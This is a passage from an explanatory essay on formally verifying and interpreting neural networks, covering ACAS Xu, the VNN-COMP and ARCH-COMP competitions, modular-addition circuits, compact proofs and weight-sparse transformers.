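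These results describe how the work grows as models get larger. Anyone can answer all four questions by hand for a three-rule list, and for the eleven-parameter loan network too, though the network takes longer.

### The aircraft collision networks

The best-known case in network verification is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its designers calculated the best advice for a grid of possible encounters and stored the results in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, which was a problem for certified aircraft hardware. In 2016 Kyle Julian and colleagues trained neural networks to approximate the table, which cut the storage by a factor of about 1,000.

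Replacing the table with a network saved memory but made verification harder. People can check a table entry by entry, much as they check a tree, and a fixed rule determines the values between grid points. A network trained to match the table may do anything between its training points. Katz and colleagues built Reluplex largely to find out what these networks did between those points.

The 45 networks each have 300 hidden units and about 13,000 parameters. Each network takes five inputs describing the encounter, including the other aircraft's distance, direction and speed. Its five outputs score the possible advice: no turn needed, or a weak or strong turn to either side. Katz and colleagues wrote ten specifications. One requires that the network never advise that no turn is needed when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed.

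Katz and colleagues proved some of the specifications and found counterexamples to others. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The standard set now has 186 checks, which test four of the specifications on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each. In 2025 three tools completed all of them with a limit of 116 seconds per check. The specification held in 139 cases and failed in 47. Not every failure reveals a fault in the system, because Katz and colleagues did not originally apply all four specifications to every network.

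The proofs cover ranges of inputs that contain infinitely many encounters, which no amount of testing could do. However, they cover only the ten specifications and don't show that the networks agree with the table everywhere. They also concern one piece of advice at a time, so they don't show that an aircraft following one piece of advice after another would stay clear of the other aircraft.

### How far the tools have come

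VNN-COMP is an annual competition in which the organisers run each verification tool on the same kinds of hardware, with a time limit for each check. In the 2025 round, the smallest networks had about 100 parameters and the largest had 138 million. The table gives some results for the winner, α,β-CROWN, which runs on graphics processors and uses straight-line bounds and branch and bound. "Unresolved" means that the tool reached no answer within the time limit.

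| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Proved | Violated | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone stability | 275 | 6 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 15 | 17 | 0 |
| Road image generators | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 9 | 12 | 0 |
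| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 1–150,528 | 17 | 1 | 0 |

The verifier α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 of the 2,699 checks in the main track's 16 benchmarks, proving 1,493 specifications and finding counterexamples to 1,082. Of the 124 checks it left open, 96 came from two sets of image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. In the nine extra benchmarks, it settled 606 of 749 checks.

Parameter count doesn't determine how hard a network is to verify. The lattice networks have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and five of the seven tools settled every check on them. The vision transformers have about a thousandth as many parameters, yet α,β-CROWN left more than a third of their checks unsettled. These were small versions, with two or three layers, of the type of network used in language models. Their checks let each of the 3,072 colour values in a picture change by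 up to 1/255, a single step of brightness, which still permits more than 10¹⁴⁶⁵ different pictures.

The share left unresolved depends partly on how the people who proposed each benchmark chose its checks. The α,β-CROWN team itself proposed the vision transformer benchmark. It removed pictures for which a standard attack succeeded, which is why the table shows no violations. It also removed pictures for which a simple method could already prove the property. Kaulen and colleagues' results therefore show how the tools perform on hard cases rather than on a typical picture.

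The result for VGG-16, the largest network, is also limited because it comes from only 18 checks, each covering small changes to a single photograph. Some checks let one pixel change and others let every pixel change, so the tools' success wasn't only because few inputs varied. But proving that a classifier gives the same label to all near-copies of one picture doesn't show how it will label other pictures, or that it is accurate. The two vision transformers labelled only about 60% of ordinary test pictures correctly, and a tool can still prove that their labels are stable.

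Specifications for a whole input space are more like the one for the loan rule list, and researchers have tried to verify them mainly on small networks. A 2025 benchmark tested whether a safety condition for a control system held in every state within set limits. Its networks had 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs. Only one tool, α,β-CROWN, settled all twelve checks.

The verifier α,β-CROWN reached a result in 43 of 45 checks on three traffic-sign classifiers. In all 43, it found a small change to the image that altered the network's classification.

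König and colleagues tested several verification tools on 79 image networks, from the point of view of a user who cannot tune each tool for each task. The experiments took about 16 years of CPU time and another year of GPU time. No tool was best on every check, and tools often solved cases that others could not. Most supported only ReLU networks. Users should therefore expect to try several tools, and may find that none supports their network.

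The 2026 round was larger, with 13 tools and 3,618 checks, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. α,β-CROWN won again, followed by vibecheck, which its developers produced in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. The largest network was still the 138-million-parameter VGG-16. Perhaps the more important change was a new language for writing specifications. The old language could not describe properties that involve running the same network twice, such as "more missed payments never lower the predicted risk". The new one can, and one of the new benchmarks tests properties of this kind on the ACAS Xu networks.

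### When a proof is wrong

Anyone can recheck the four-line proof about the loan rule list. A proof about a large network is usually just an output of "holds" from a complicated program, which may have bugs. One benchmark in 2025 tested for such bugs with 50 checks whose counterexamples its designers had hidden in advance. NeuralSAT, which came second overall, wrongly reported that the specification held in 12 of them, and CORA did so in 18.

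The competition tool NNV includes a method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, not strict proofs. NNV reported that the specification held in 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 checks, far more than any other tool, but the organisers counted 19 of those verdicts as wrong under one of the two scoring rules.

Another problem is that most proofs treat a network's numbers as exact, but computers round them, and different hardware can round differently. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a specification on one machine but satisfied it on another. The organisers tightened their rules in 2026, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases still depend on how the network is run. In the longer term, the organisers want tools to produce proofs that a separate, simpler program can check.

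### Networks that steer something

A controller's output affects its next input. If a network tilts a drone, the drone moves, and the network then receives a new position. A proof about such a system has to follow the whole set of possible positions from step to step, and any looseness in the bounds at one step carries over to the next.

A separate competition, ARCH-COMP, covers these systems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools did on 12 benchmarks, including a cruise control, a quadrotor and a cart balancing a pole. The controllers had at most a thousand units and five hidden layers, making them far smaller than many of the networks in VNN-COMP. Even so, two benchmarks remained unsolved as written. For the cart, one tool succeeded only after each range of starting values was cut to 40% of its original width. For a spacecraft docking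 task, simulations suggested that the controller was safe, but no tool could prove it. Sasaki and colleagues describe the controller and the physics as relatively simple and blame the specification, in which the speed limit depends on the distance to the other craft through square roots of sums of squares.

Training can affect how long a network takes to verify more than its size does. One benchmark has two controllers for a robot that must avoid an obstacle, both with two hidden layers of 64 units. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the one with standard training and 2.3 seconds to verify the one trained to cope with uncertain inputs.

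The collision benchmark in ARCH-COMP comes closer to answering the question that the original ACAS Xu proofs left open. It uses a related system, VerticalCAS, that tells pilots to climb or descend. An aircraft is descending towards another 129 to 133 feet below it, and they will overlap horizontally in 25 seconds. The specification requires their altitudes to differ by more than 100 feet at the end of each of the next ten seconds. If the pilot always responds to the advice with the middle allowed acceleration, the specification holds for descent rates of 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second and fails for 25.5 and 28.5. If the pilot always chooses the worst allowed acceleration, it holds only for 19.5.

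It would be easy to conclude that the networks give bad advice during fast descents, but a short calculation suggests otherwise. The strongest acceleration in the benchmark is a third of gravity, or 10.73 feet per second squared. Suppose the pilot starts 129 feet above the other aircraft, descending at 25.5 feet per second, and pulls up that hard at once. The separation after two seconds is

129 − 2 × 25.5 + ½ × 10.73 × 2² = 99.5 feet

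No advice could have satisfied the specification, which is also stricter than avoiding a near-collision. The benchmark defines a near-collision as being both within 100 feet vertically and within 500 feet horizontally. When the ten seconds are over, the aircraft are still 15 seconds from overlapping horizontally. The tools' results are correct for the specification, but a pilot would want to know something slightly different, which is whether the aircraft will avoid a near-collision.

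A small change in the assumptions can also reverse a verification result. In one benchmark, a neural network controller has to swing a pendulum into a safe range within half a second. Three tools modelled the controller as updating its output 20 times a second, as the benchmark specifies, and proved that it succeeds. The fourth, immrax, can only handle a controller that reacts continuously, and under that assumption it found a case in which the same network fails.

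### Writing down what a model should do

A readable model does not come with a specification either. Someone can prove in seconds that the original pneumonia regression violates the property "asthma never lowers the predicted risk", but whether the model should satisfy that property depends on whether a hospital or an insurer is using it. Reading a small model can still suggest properties to check, as the graphs for chest pain and heart disease did.

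Specifications are hardest to write for language. The closest VNN-COMP comes to one is a benchmark called safeNLP, which uses two sets of sentences: questions asking whether a chatbot is human, and medical queries to which a chatbot might give harmful answers. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the benchmark's designers shortened to 30. A small network with about 4,000 parameters then sorts the sentences into two classes. Nobody can define "every way of asking this question", so the designers generated rewordings of each sentence, some with another language model, and drew the smallest box that contained all of their number lists. The specification requires the small network to classify every point in the box correctly.

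α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 of these checks, proving 433 and finding violations in 647. What the results say about sentences is less clear. A box contains many points that no sentence produces, so a violation may never occur in practice. A user may also phrase the question in a way that falls outside the box, and then the proof doesn't apply. Nobody verified the language model that produces the numbers. The mathematics is sound, but the box is only a rough stand-in for the meaning of a sentence.

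A full language model has too many possible inputs to check one by one. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 fragments. Better bounds might help, and so might an understanding of how the network works, if it shows which cases a proof can treat together. But a proof also needs a specification of what the model should do, and neither would supply one. People want language models to be honest, to refuse dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones, and to do what the user meant. No one has a formula for any of these that a verification tool could use, and proposals for provably safe AI would also need formulas for effects on the outside world.

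Some requirements are precise, such as that the output must be valid computer code, but a simple program outside the model can often enforce these. Suppose a company wants its chatbot never to reveal a password. A filter of a few lines can guarantee that the output never contains the exact password, but the chatbot could still spell it backwards or give it as the first letters of a poem's lines. The company wants to forbid any output from which a reader could work out the password, which is much harder to define.

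## Is a small neural network readable because it is small?

Some tasks are easy to specify. If a network has to add two whole numbers or pick the largest of four, every input has one right answer, and researchers can run a small enough network on every possible input. They then know everything the network does and can concentrate on how it does it. If smallness alone makes a network readable, these networks should be easy to read.

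### Addition on a clock with 113 hours

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies a network that does modular addition, which means it adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, 100 + 20 gives 7.

The network was a transformer, the type used in language models, with a single layer. An attention step combined information about the two inputs, and 512 hidden units processed the result. The published dimensions imply about 227,000 parameters, or nearly 18 for each of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network was trained on 30% of the pairs. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest. Its accuracy on the rest jumped to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this delayed jump *grokking*.

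From the weights, Nanda and colleagues worked out that the network places numbers on a circle and adds them by rotation. It places the number a at the angle wa, where w is 360° × k/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. It first looks up the sine and cosine of the angles for a and b. It then combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

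sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

Finally, it gives every candidate answer c the score

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc)

which is highest when c is the right answer.

The calculation is easy to follow on a 12-hour clock with k = 1, where each hour is 30°. Adding 8 and 6 means adding the angles 240° and 180°. Their cosines are −0.5 and −1, and their sines are −0.87 and 0. The identities give a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of 0.87 for the sum, which is the angle 60°, or 2 o'clock. Candidate 2 gets a score of 1, candidates 1 and 3 get 0.87, and candidate 8 gets −1.

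The right answer, 2, scores only 0.13 more than the nearest wrong answers, 1 and 3. A second circle with k = 5, where each hour is 150°, also gives candidate 2 a score of 1, but it gives 1 and 3 a score of −0.87. Adding the scores from both circles gives candidate 2 a total of 2, while the best wrong answers, 0 and 4, total 1. The trained network combined scores in the same way, using five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). With only one, a wrong answer would have scored within 0.002 of the right one.

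### The evidence for the clock

Nanda and colleagues checked this account in several ways. Of 56 possible frequencies, only six appeared strongly in the numbers that represent the inputs, and later parts of the network used five of those. The formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the output scores. A simple combination of sines and cosines at a single frequency accounted for at least 85% of the variation in 433 of the 512 hidden units.

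The ablations are the most convincing evidence. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's output greatly increased its error, while removing everything else reduced the error by 70%, so the parts the formula left out were mostly noise. The researchers also found ten directions in the hidden units' activity, two for each frequency, that carried the result to the output. When they removed those ten, the network did worse than random guessing.

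Reading the network also let Nanda and colleagues measure how well the five frequencies did by themselves at each stage of training. They found that the clock mechanism had formed gradually, undetected by testing, well before accuracy on new pairs jumped. The jump came when training removed the memorised answers that had been interfering with the mechanism.

People have read at least one network with 227,000 parameters, but it took a lot of manual work. It also took the right mathematics, as a related case shows. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes a one-layer transformer that multiplies numbers modulo 113. When researchers looked for the waves that explain addition, they found a jumble of every frequency, which suggested a less interpretable algorithm. The jumble disappears if each number is relabelled by its discrete logarithm, the power to which a fixed number must be raised to produce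 it.

Modulo 7, for instance, the powers of 3 from 3⁰ to 3⁵ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Direct multiplication gives the same answer, because 12 leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7. The network can therefore multiply by adding exponents, which wrap around after six steps like hours on a clock. The network became easier to read once someone noticed this, though its weights had not changed.

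### A second algorithm for the same task

Networks do not always learn modular addition with the Clock algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found that many used a different method, which they named the Pizza algorithm.

It also starts with numbers on a circle, but instead of adding the angles it takes the midpoint between the two points. On a 12-hour clock, 8 + 6 and 1 + 1 both equal 2. The midpoint of 8 and 6 lies at 210° and the midpoint of 1 and 1 lies at 30°, which are on the same line through the centre. Every sum has its own line, so the network can find the answer from the line the midpoint is on, as if the circle were cut into slices of pizza.

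The method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other, because their midpoint is then the centre of the circle whatever their sum. On a circle with 12 positions, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, though the sums are 8 and 10. With 59 positions no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still cause errors. The trained network used several circles with different spacings, so a pair nearly opposite on one was closer together on another. A Pizza network was right on 32.8% of pairs with one circle and 91.4% with three.

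The Clock method has to multiply numbers that depend on a by numbers that depend on b, which attention can do. The Pizza method needs only absolute values, each of which two ordinary hidden units can calculate, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). When Zhong and colleagues gradually replaced the attention weights with constants, they saw a sharp change from the Clock method to the Pizza method.

The two algorithms produce different output scores. A clock gives the right answer the same score however far apart a and b are, while the Pizza method multiplies that score by |cos(w(a−b)/2)|. For each circle in one network, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores. The clock formula accounted for about 75% even though the network was not using a clock, so a formula can fit most of a network's output and still describe the wrong algorithm.

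Most of the networks used neither the clock nor the pizza method in its usual form. Only 34% of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers on clean circles, as did 6% to 12% of networks with two to four layers. Others arranged the numbers along a line or a looping three-dimensional curve, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study. The test for a clean circle was strict, so some of the excluded networks may have used something close to the clock or pizza method. Even so, someone who has read one modular-addition network can't assume that the next one works the same way.

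### Turning an explanation into a proof

A fit of 75% or 95% doesn't measure how much of a network an explanation has missed. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed the stricter test of using the explanation to prove that the network reaches some minimum accuracy. Unlike the general verifiers described earlier, such a proof relies on knowing what the parts of the network do, and it covers all inputs.

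Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks to return the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each network has a single attention step, no hidden ReLU units and about 8,300 parameters. The networks averaged 99.92% accuracy.

In their reading, the network gives more attention to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to into the output. On average, raising a number by one multiplies its attention relative to each of the others by about 3.4. If the inputs are 20, 20, 20 and 21, the 21 gets about 53% of the attention, slightly more than the three 20s combined. Copying is less reliable for numbers below about 7, but all four are that small in only about 0.01% of inputs.

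The most direct proof of accuracy runs the network on all 16.8 million inputs and requires no understanding. Gross and colleagues shortened it using facts about how the network works. Because attention forms a weighted average, the combined effect of two numbers lies between their separate effects. A proof can therefore skip the input 40, 30, 7, 12 if the network is right on simpler inputs with the same largest and last numbers, such as 40, 30, 30, 12 and 40, 7, 7, 12. A shorter proof also uses attention's dependence mainly on a number's size. It groups numbers well below the largest and checks only the worst effect that any of them could have.

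The table gives averages over the 151 networks. The last column is the number of values someone would still have to measure to describe a network's behaviour fully, if the proof's assumptions were right.

| Proof | Accuracy proved | Operations | Values left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.9% | 141 trillion | 1 billion |
| Treat the network's main paths separately | 95.3% | 34 million | 16,000 |
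| Also use the full reading | 70.2% | 2 million | 8,000 |
| The same, with cruder estimates of error | 34.9% | 2 million | 8,000 |

Understanding how a network works shortens a proof of its accuracy because it shows which cases will come out alike, so one check can cover many. But shorter proofs guarantee less accuracy, because the explanation of the network is only approximately true. Unlike an ordinary ablation, a proof has to account for the worst effect that the unexplained parts of the network could have on accuracy. If two proofs are equally long, the one that guarantees more accuracy puts a tighter limit on that effect.

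The tightness of the bound therefore indicates how accurate the explanation is. The explanation assumes that attention varies along a single dimension, the size of the number, which is closer to the truth in some of the 151 networks than in others. Gross and colleagues could generally prove tighter bounds, with proofs of the same length, for networks that fitted the explanation better. For the type of proof with the clearest trend, the fit accounted for 41% of the variation in the bound.

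### How small errors spoil a proof

Worst-case bounds become loose when errors can build up. Suppose a network has 100 stages and an explanation gets each stage right to within 1%. If the errors are random, some raise the result and others lower it, and the total error will typically be about 10%. A proof that doesn't use any information about the errors' direction has to allow for all of them going the same way, in which case the result could be 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7, times what it should be. The right answer might therefore score well above the alternatives in practice without any guarantee that it always will.

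Gross and colleagues had difficulty proving useful guarantees even for a network with one layer. Its attention scores come from multiplying several weight matrices together. Simplifying the product caused little error, but when the researchers simplified each matrix separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the proof guaranteed essentially nothing. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why random errors in a network don't accumulate. If so, long proofs may be unavoidable even for networks that people understand fairly well, and guarantees about typical behaviour may be a more realistic goal.

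### Two published explanations put to the test

Compact proofs were useful in a dispute about networks that combine permutations. A permutation of five items is like a shuffle of five cards, and there are 120 of them. The network receives one of 14,400 possible pairs of permutations and has to output the single permutation that has the same effect as applying one after the other.

Researchers have published two explanations of how such networks work. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), the network turns each shuffle into a matrix and multiplies the matrices. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that each hidden unit instead tracks a fact such as whether the combined shuffle moves the first card to third place. Both explanations had seemed valid, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi say in *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) that the two mechanisms are inconsistent with each other.

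Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that each account contained a real observation but was incomplete. The first did not explain how ReLU units could multiply matrices. The second described when a unit's inputs should cancel out, but many choices of weights meet that condition, including some that would make the network fail.

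Their explanation is that the weights come from a small set of arrows that a shuffle only rearranges. The main example has five arrows, evenly spaced in four dimensions, and the network uses at least one hidden unit for each of the 25 ordered pairs of arrows. An ideal network of this kind treats all 14,400 pairs of shuffles alike, so checking one pair is enough to check them all. A program then calculates how far the trained network could be from the ideal one, and counts a pair as proved if the right answer's lead is larger than that distance.

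Wu and colleagues tried this on 100 trained networks, whose true accuracy averaged 100%. The explanation based on tracking moves gave a guaranteed accuracy of 0% for every network. Their own explanation gave at least 95% for 45 of the networks and close to 0% for roughly half. The proofs took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds to run every input.

When the researchers inspected the networks they could prove little about, they found that many departed from the explanation, for example by lacking units for some pairs of arrows. In the 55 networks without such departures, the average guarantee was 91.7%. The explanation also solved an old puzzle. Networks learn one four-dimensional pattern far more often than another because the first needs at least 25 hidden units and the second at least 100.

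A result of 0% is weaker evidence than it looks, because turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices. Wu and colleagues accept that they may have made needlessly harsh assumptions about the earlier explanation. But they also repeated the interventions that Stander and colleagues had used to support that explanation on a network for which it could not be true, and the results again supported it. Passing such interventions is therefore only weak evidence that an explanation is right, though failing them can still count against it.

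### 45,543 interpretations of one tiny network

To find out how many wrong explanations could pass such tests, Méloux, Portet and colleagues used networks so small that they could list the candidates (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025). Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each and one output, for a total of 25 parameters if every unit has a constant. It computes exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1.

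One of the two usual ways to explain a network is to find a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour by itself, and then work out what each unit in the circuit does. Méloux and colleagues tried every circuit in the XOR network and found 85 that made no mistakes. They then looked for ways to label each circuit's units as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that were consistent with the units' activity. They found an average of 535.8 labellings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

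Others begin with an algorithm and look for it in the network. There are many algorithms for XOR, including these two:

(a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)

(a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)

Suppose a researcher thinks that certain units hold the value of "a OR b" in the first algorithm. To test this, they run the network on the inputs 1 and 0, where that value is 1, and copy the activity of those units into a run on 0 and 0. According to the algorithm, the output should change from 0 to 1. If the network's output matches the algorithm's for every such swap, the explanation gets a perfect score. Méloux and colleagues tested only two algorithms this way, but found 159 places in the network where one or the other scored perfectly, with each algorithm doing so in at least one place.

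Larger networks had more possible explanations. When the researchers increased the hidden layers from two units to five (from 15 parameters to 51 in total), the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. The counts for the first approach are too low because the researchers skipped the larger circuits. But even very small networks rarely had only one explanation. Fewer than 2% of all the networks had exactly one valid location for an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpretation of a circuit.

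XOR is an extreme case because it has only four combinations of inputs, which leaves few chances for an explanation to fail. Training a network on more logic gates at once reduced the number of valid explanations, but only up to about four gates. A larger network trained on more varied data, to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one.

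Later work suggests that large networks have the same problem. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a proof that several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour. A large network contains so many possible circuits that some will add up to almost the same output, much as 3 + 8 and 5 + 6 both make 11. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) also found signs that circuits are not unique, in experiments on language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

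### Do rival explanations matter?

Méloux and colleagues themselves discuss the reply that an explanation doesn't have to be the only valid one. It may be enough that the explanation lets people predict and change what the network does. Physicists, for example, use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics to describe the motion of a planet. The two start from different quantities but give identical predictions.

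This is a good reply if the explanations agree wherever someone intends to use them. But a table with four rows perfectly predicts the XOR network's behaviour without explaining it. People need explanations mainly for inputs they can't test and changes they haven't yet made, and explanations that pass the same tests may disagree in those cases. The physicists have a proof that their two theories agree, but someone with two circuits usually has only a list of inputs on which both worked.

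Evidence from larger models is mixed on whether rival explanations are harmless. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) cites work in which circuits that looked different carried out the same computation, but found that its own rival circuits were not functionally interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that alternative groups of neurons are common when a language model is unsure of its answer and less common when it is confident. Rival explanations may therefore be harmless in some cases, but researchers have to check each time.

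Compact proofs help because they must account for the parts of a network that an explanation leaves out. But they don't guarantee a single explanation, since two different explanations could each lead to a short proof with a tight bound.

### What few parameters leave out

A small neural network is not necessarily readable. In 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on AI safety theory, released *AlgZoo*, a set of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, as a challenge to anyone who hopes to understand networks completely. According to a summary of *AlgZoo*, the largest network that ARC thinks it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters.

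ARC's demanding standard for full understanding explains part of the contrast with the 227,000-parameter modular-addition network. Most of the rest probably comes from the tasks. Mathematicians had long known how to add by rotating a circle, so once Nanda and colleagues recognised the waves, they could give a meaning to nearly every part of the network. Without such a theory, 100 weights can be harder to interpret than 100,000. The Tiny Recursive Model is another small network that lacks one, and its 5 million weights remain uninterpreted.

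Having few parameters makes a network easier to study. It let Méloux and colleagues count every small circuit and Gross and colleagues check every input. But a model is readable when each part has a stated meaning, and the form of a points score or a rule list fixes those meanings before training. CORELS found more than one rule list in the Broward County data, but each list shows which conditions it checks and in what order, so nobody has to choose among 45,543 interpretations of it.

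## Can a language model be trained so that its parts are readable?

The parts of an ordinary language model have no meanings fixed in advance, but two companies have changed how they train language models to make the parts easier to read. OpenAI trained models in which nearly every weight is zero, so that people can trace some calculations from start to finish. Guide Labs added a layer of named concepts just before a model's output. OpenAI's method makes more of the model readable but needs at least a hundred times as much computing, while Guide Labs' method needs much less computing but doesn't make most of the network easier to read.

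### Keeping one weight in a thousand

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained a series of small transformers on Python code. They wanted to reduce superposition, the sharing of neurons between unrelated concepts, so they gave each neuron only a few connections. This makes it harder for training to spread a concept across many neurons.

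After each training step, the procedure keeps only the weights furthest from zero in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. If it keeps half of the weights 0.9, −0.7, 0.2 and −0.1, the result is 0.9, −0.7, 0 and 0. The next step still calculates updates for the two zeros, so either can become nonzero again if its update is large enough. The share of weights kept falls gradually over the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

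For a model of a given size, keeping fewer nonzero weights made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights gave smaller circuits and better predictions, presumably because those weights could go in more places.

These models are tiny compared with those behind chatbots. Most had eight layers, used a vocabulary of 2,048 code fragments and could process 256 at a time. Their training data was Python written by other OpenAI models, some of it deliberately simple and repetitive.

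### Cutting a model down to one task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of Python. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to put a colon after "while True" but start a new line after "return True".

For each task, a pruning procedure looks for the smallest part of the model that can do it. The procedure gives every node an on-off switch, where a node is a neuron or one of the individual numbers that a layer reads, writes or uses for attention. Switching a node off freezes it at its average value over the training text, so it no longer responds to the input. The procedure then looks for the switch settings that minimise

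error on the task + λ × number of nodes left on

This is the same kind of trade-off between accuracy and length that produces a rule list. A switch can't move in small steps, so the procedure replaces it with a smooth curve when calculating derivatives. The researchers usually looked for the smallest circuit with an average loss of 0.15, the loss of a model that always gives the right answer a probability of about 86%.

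The circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary model that predicted Python equally well. When the researchers removed only the circuit for a task, performance on that task fell sharply. But a small circuit is not necessarily readable, so they worked through three circuits by hand.

### How a model closes a string

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Two neurons in the first layer respond to the fragment that opens the string. One is positive for both kinds of quotation mark, so it detects that a string has opened. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it distinguishes the two.

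When the string has to end, a later attention step uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies its type. In an invented example with ten earlier fragments, the opening mark gets an attention score of 5 and the other nine get 0. Attention is proportional to e raised to the score, so the opening mark receives 148/(148 + 9), or 94% of it. If the type neuron is +1 for a double mark, −1 for a single mark and 0 elsewhere, the attention step outputs 0.94 or −0.94. The model writes a double mark if the output is positive and a single mark if it is negative.

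Each number in this circuit has a role that a person can state, unlike the weights in the loan network. The circuit's main parts have only 41 connections to the rest of the model, nine of which the circuit uses. Gao and colleagues therefore think someone could have found the circuit without knowing the task in advance. Throughout the training text, one of its nodes is positive inside double-quoted strings and negative inside single-quoted ones. However, Gao and colleagues picked that node as a good example and say others have less consistent meanings.

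### A bracket counter that can be fooled

Another task is to decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention step detects opening brackets and averages the result over all earlier fragments. A later attention step compares this average with a threshold, and the model closes two brackets if the average is above it.

The weakness is that the model averages the detector's values instead of counting brackets. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the detector is 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.07. After 20 fragments, a nested list with two opening brackets has an average of 0.10 and a flat list with one has an average of 0.05, so the model gets both right. After 40 fragments, the nested list's average is only 0.05, and the model will close only one bracket. A stray opening bracket in an earlier comment should cause the opposite mistake,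 because it raises a flat list's average after 20 fragments to 0.10.

Gao and colleagues tried both kinds of input, and the model made both mistakes. Both the extracted circuit and the full model failed on long nested lists, and ordinary models of similar ability failed in the same way. This is better evidence for the explanation than a good fit to the 20 tasks, because the explanation correctly predicted mistakes on inputs that nobody had used to find it.

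The bracket circuit was harder to isolate than the quotation circuit. Gao and colleagues removed some redundant parts by hand and rescaled others to compensate, which left a published version with 7 nodes and 4 connections. Its six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and the parts left out of the description have another 1,217. They doubt that anyone could have traced the circuit without knowing the task. They only partly understood the third circuit, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string. It copies the variable's name to the place where the program defines it and looks it up later.

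### The price of sparse weights

Each of the three circuits took about a researcher-day to interpret, and the researchers had chosen them because they looked simple. Interpreting a whole model this way would take far longer, since even these small models do many more than 20 tasks.

Computing is a bigger obstacle, because sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much of it as ordinary models of similar ability, both for training and for use. The chips that run language models are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't fill those blocks. According to Gao and colleagues, Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on solid blocks and about 60 trillion on everything else. Better software would help, but the researchers argue that even a purpose-built chip couldn't close the gap, because it would need space for wiring to send each weight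 separately to the right place.

Researchers who train sparse language models, in which most weights are zero, conclude that nobody could feasibly train a leading model this way. They have also had trouble keeping circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights, which is less than a thousandth of GPT-3's parameter count. They hope to build sparse models as capable as GPT-3 and look for patterns that also occur in ordinary models.

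Researchers have also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate the activity of each into that of the other. In a first test, they changed the sparse model's record of the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to write the other kind of mark. A similar change on the "while True" task had a weaker effect. These tests show that at least some of the sparse model's parts correspond to something in the ordinary one, but they covered only two tasks in a four-layer model.

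How faithful the circuits are is also in some doubt. Freezing a node at its average is a lenient test of whether the node matters. A stricter test, causal scrubbing, replaces the node's value with values from unrelated text and also swaps values that supposedly mean the same thing. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't fully pass this test. Several explanations can pass the easier tests at once, as with the tiny XOR network.

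### Explaining one weight at a time

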